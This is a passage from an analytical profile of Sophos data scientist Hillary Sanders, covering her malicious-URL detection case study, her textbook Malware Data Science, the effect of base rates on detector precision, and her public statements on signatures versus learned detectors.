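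The first URL, on the domain firstleadforex, scored about .998, although the training data had nothing from that domain. LIME attributed the score mainly to the pieces "co" and "cc" at the end of the address. About half of the URLs ending in ".cc" in Sophos' database were malicious, as were 97% of those with a related ending, apparently ".co.cc". Sanders still found .998 surprisingly high and thought the model was probably using other patterns as well.

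The second URL scored .999977 and resembled many past malicious URLs. When it first appeared, on 6 December 2020, Sophos rated it low risk and took eight hours to correct the mistake. The model would have blocked it immediately.

The third URL, first seen on 11 November 2020, consisted of a numerical IP address followed by several strings of random-looking characters. It scored .9998. According to LIME, every piece made the URL look more malicious, the IP address most of all. Sanders expected to find many earlier malicious URLs from the same address, but the database had only three URLs from it: one malicious, one harmless and one unknown. Neighbouring addresses did not have much history of malware either.

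She then suspected a bug in how Sophos recorded the dates of its training data. If later URLs had got into the training set, the model might have memorised the answer. She cited a rule of data science, "if something looks really interesting or impressive, it's probably a bug", but she checked and found none. She attributed the result to more general signs that the model had learned. Harmless sites usually have a named domain, about a third of the URLs in the database whose IP address began with 70 were malicious, and random-looking strings are common in malicious URLs.

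To test this, she edited the URL and scored it again. When she changed both the IP address and the letters after it but kept the overall pattern, the score stayed high, so it did not depend on that exact address or those exact strings. The score fell when she substituted a trusted Microsoft Outlook address. It also fell with most endings that broke the random pattern, such as ".html", but not with ".exe", an ending that often belongs to malware downloads.

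These edits are better evidence for her explanation than LIME alone, because they test whole patterns, while LIME only removes pieces. They also expose a weakness, since an attacker who controls a server can usually add ".html" to an address easily. Sanders acknowledged that a few letters had changed the score a lot, but said this was not necessarily bad. She did not discuss whether attackers could exploit it.

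The three examples prove that the model could catch some new malicious URLs before Sophos' other systems did, but not how often, because Sanders did not say how many URLs in her sample the model missed. Sophos eventually blocked every URL in the sample, so the sample contained no harmless URLs to test for false alarms and no malicious ones that Sophos never identified. To estimate the model's accuracy, she would have had to score all the URLs from the same period, including harmless ones, and count both false alarms and missed malicious URLs.

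Sanders did not present the examples as such an estimate. She wrote that the model could not have memorised URLs missing from its training data, but it could still be overfitting to that data as a whole. Testing on later URLs from the same source might not reveal this. She therefore advised developers to keep checking accuracy on recent production data, meaning what customers encounter, as well as on later data from the training source.

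## The book, the teaching and her public statements

Between her Black Hat talk and the 2021 studies, Sanders also taught people who were new to machine learning. Her largest teaching work is *Malware Data Science*, a 272-page textbook that Saxe and Sanders published with No Starch Press in September 2018. It is a beginner to intermediate book for malware analysts who want to learn data science and data scientists interested in security. Readers need to know some programming because the examples are in Python. Saxe and Sanders supplied the code, sample data and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the necessary software installed.

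### From analysing malware to detecting it

The first three of the twelve chapters in Saxe and Sanders' book explain how to examine a single malicious program. Static analysis studies a file without running it, disassembly turns its machine code back into readable instructions, and dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does. The next two chapters explain how to compare many files to find attacks that belong to the same campaign or programs that share code.

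The chapter on shared code measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two files have in common divided by the number found in either. If one file has 100 features, another has 80, and they share 60, there are 120 different features in total and the index is 60/120, or 0.5. An analyst can calculate the index for every pair of files and draw a graph that links the pairs scoring above some threshold. Clusters in the graph suggest a common origin, although unrelated attackers can buy or copy the same code.

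Comparing every pair of files soon takes a lot of computation, because ten thousand files make about 50 million pairs and ten million files make about 50 trillion. According to the publisher's description, malware grows by tens of millions of new files a year, so the chapter also covers faster comparison methods and a searchable database of earlier samples.

Chapters 6 to 8 explain how machine-learning detectors work and how to evaluate and build them. After a chapter on charting malware trends, the book introduces deep learning and shows readers how to build a neural-network detector with Keras, a Python library that supplies ready-made network layers. The last chapter is about becoming a security data scientist and describes a typical day.

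In its description, the publisher also promises that readers will "catch 0-day vulnerabilities" with their own detector. This is misleading, because a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A malware detector may recognise a malicious program that exploits such a flaw, but it does not find the flaw.

It is unclear which chapters Sanders wrote. The evaluation chapter, whose opening appears in O'Reilly's *Evaluating Malware Detection Systems*, uses "I" without identifying the writer. The publisher's description names only Saxe as the person introducing the methods, and a biography of him in Infosecurity Magazine describes him as the book's author "with Hillary Sanders". This may mean that he wrote more of it, but publishers often give the first author more prominence. The deep learning chapters would suit Sanders' job and Saxe's equally well, since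 he had helped design the company's URL network.

The evaluation chapter opens by listing cross-validation among the essential concepts that the following chapter will introduce. A year earlier, Sanders and Saxe had advised against using cross-validation to choose security models and preferred tests on later data. The two positions are compatible because cross-validation is a good way for a beginner to check whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it mixes old and new data, so it can't show how well the model will work on later data.

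### Why most alarms can be false

One subject of the evaluation chapter is the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious. It determines a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. With a detection rate D, a false positive rate F and a base rate b:

precision = D × b / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all items that the detector correctly flags. The denominator adds the share that it wrongly flags. When b is small, almost every item is harmless, so even a low F can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

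*How much malware is out there, anyway?* (2020), a post from Sophos' AI group, estimates that about 0.4% of the files reported by its customers' computers during part of May 2020 were malicious, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.6%. The table applies these realistic base rates to a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of malware. Its first row is a test set that is half malware.

| Malicious files per 100,000 | Malicious files caught | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
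|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 600 | 540 | 35% | 84% |
| 400 | 360 | 27% | 78% |
| 60 | 54 | 5% | 35% |

The detector separates malicious files from harmless ones equally well in every row, and its ROC curve would be the same. But at a 1% false positive rate, nearly three in four alarms would be false for a customer with the estimated 0.4% of files that are malware, while almost none would be false on the developers' balanced test set.

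The base rate is hard to measure because nobody knows the true class of most customer files. Sophos explained its method with an invented disease. Of 35,000 people tested, 2,029 are positive, and the test has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 3%. The share of positives, 5.8%, is a mixture of correct and false results, so the formula for the base rate is:

b = (share flagged − F) / (D − F) = (0.058 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 3.04%

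The unrounded share gives about 1,064 infected people. The test finds 1,011 of them and also flags 1,018 healthy people, so slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong.

Sophos reached the same estimate by simulation, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The program tries many possible infection rates, simulates the number of positive tests for each, and keeps the rates that produce close to 2,029 positives. Most of the rates it keeps lie between 2.74% and 3.36%.

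With malware, the detection rate and the false positive rate are uncertain too. Sophos estimated them from customer files that it happened to have labels for, and varied them in the simulation along with the base rate. For one week in May 2020, it estimated that the model had missed about 40,000 malicious files and that very few of its alarms were false. The model missed that many because Sophos had set a high threshold, which it chose because malware is so rare. Other parts of the product could still catch some of the missed files.

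The estimate assumes that labelled data resemble the rest of what customers encounter, which Sanders had questioned in 2017. If the labelled files are easier to judge than the others, the detection rate will look too high and the estimate of missed malware will be too low. The estimate also depends on the false positive rate. In the disease example, if that rate were actually 2% instead of 3%, the estimated infection rate would rise from 3.04% to 4.08%.

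### Reviews and an introductory talk

The known reviews of Saxe and Sanders' book are favourable. The most detailed, Rothke's *Ben's Book of the Month*, was written for the security conference company RSA Conference and reposted by Security Boulevard in December 2018. Rothke, a security manager at the advertising technology company Tapad, called the book "a highly technical and effective guide" and recommended it to people who want to become security data scientists. The distributor's page also quotes DMFR Security, which considered the book "an excellent introduction" for readers new to data science or machine learning.

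Rothke's review mostly describes the book's contents. He did not report trying the code or compare the book with others, so the review is better evidence of whom the book suits than of how well its detectors work. He also quoted the book's definition of malware, "executable programs written with malicious intent", which excludes the malicious web addresses that Sanders studied in 2017 and 2021.

Seven weeks before the book came out, Sanders gave a beginners' talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. TheTVDB's *An Introduction to Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2018) dates it to 7 August 2018. The course directory Class Central lists the recording at 57 minutes, more than twice the length of her Black Hat talk.

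According to the abstract, the talk was to begin with simple examples of machine learning, then explain "exactly how" neural networks work and why they are good at detecting new threats, and end with a demonstration of a deep learning program from Sophos. The abstract doesn't mention the problem of unrepresentative training data, although Sanders may have discussed it in the talk.

### Signatures and learned detectors

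Sanders gave her clearest public opinion on signatures in her June 2017 interview with Sheridan for the security news site Dark Reading. She argued that signatures scale badly because vendors have to keep sending out new ones as attackers write more malware. She expected a learned detector to do better against entirely new malware because it finds more flexible patterns. She also thought the security industry did not yet use machine learning enough, and expected its use to grow as malware changed.

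Her 2021 case study partly supports this, because the URL model could catch some new malicious addresses before Sophos' other systems did, though it is unknown how often.

The argument about updates is weaker, because learned detectors need them too. Many vendors update their signatures hourly, as Rothke noted, while retraining Sophos' file detector from scratch took about a week in 2021. A learned detector can catch new malware between updates, but when it misses something, adding a signature is usually faster than retraining.

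Sanders also told Sheridan that deep learning "doesn't really require signatures". This is true of the model itself, but a security product still benefits from having signatures as well. In 2020 Sophos described its machine-learning model as one component of its endpoint product, alongside other technologies that catch what the model misses and compensate for its errors.

In the same interview she recommended wider use of machine learning, but warned that a model trained on the wrong data "might fail catastrophically" and that developers "could miss swaths of malware". She also criticised the usual evidence for machine learning, saying that research papers without time-decay or sensitivity analysis could make people who rely on their results lose trust in the field.

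### More data or better data

Her most optimistic statements come from the Intercept X interview of March 2018, in which she said that deep learning keeps getting more accurate with more data. In the copy reposted by The Tech Geeks, she also said that deep learning models could identify new malware "with stunning accuracy", despite superficial changes that might cause other systems to miss it. She added that Sophos had so much data that its models could "blow away" more traditional ones.

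The interview was part of a marketing campaign. Sophos (2018) listed it as *Intercept X: the data scientist's view*, among posts such as *Intercept X: the threat researcher's view* and *Intercept X: put to the test*. The Tech Geeks also reposted an engineer's interview from the series. Both interviews ended with a request to describe the product in one word. The engineer chose "Miraculous" and Sanders chose "Kickoff".

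Sophos also used the claim about data in its marketing. In its January press release for the product, Sophos quoted an Enterprise Strategy Group analyst as saying that "the more data it takes in, the smarter the model becomes".

This is consistent with Sanders' warning about bad data, because the two claims are about different sources of error. In their 2017 paper, Sanders and Saxe wrote that "even with great labels and a lot of data", a deep learning model is liable to fail if its training data don't resemble the data it handles in deployment. More data of the same kind will reduce the mistakes a model makes because it was trained on too few examples, but will do little about mistakes caused by kinds of malware missing from its training data.

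Suppose 20% of the malware that customers encounter is of kinds missing from the training data. A model that catches 95% of the familiar malware and 10% of the rest detects 78% overall. If training on a much larger collection from the same source raises the 95% to 99%, a test on data from that source would show 99%, but the overall rate would rise only to about 81%. If the developers instead add examples of the missing kinds, and the model then catches 80% of malware of those kinds, the overall rate reaches 92% with no improvement on the familiar malware.

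The 2017 experiment can't show how much the amount of data matters, because every training set had 10 million URLs. But the VirusTotal and mixed training sets did well, which suggests that resemblance to what customers will encounter isn't all that helps. Variety may help too, especially when developers don't know exactly what customers will encounter.

Sophos' AI engineers later made both points. They said that more training data and more accurate labels are the most reliable way to improve a model, but that large, relevant datasets are particularly hard to get in security, where the data keep changing. This is a more careful version of what Sanders said in the interview, and it agrees with her research.

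The warning about bad data could also help Sophos commercially, since a company with a large and varied collection of data benefits when buyers believe data matter. In July 2017 Sophos summarised her talk by saying that machine-learning security is "only as great as the data it feeds on". A few weeks earlier, it had advertised its deep learning as "a quantum leap" over traditional machine learning. But her paper was more than marketing, because it reported that the model trained on Sophos' own data did poorly on both of the other sources.

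### Wider AI risk and policy

Sanders has made no known public statements on AI regulation or wider risks from advanced AI. Her posts and talks on the Sophos AI site are technical, and her remarks about models failing "catastrophically" refer to detectors that miss malware.

In September 2017 Sanders's employer, Sophos, published an article called *Why Artificial Intelligence isn't SkyNet in the making* (SkyNet is the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films). The article described machine learning as "a powerful tool, not a threat to our existence". A colleague wrote it, so it is not evidence of what Sanders thinks.
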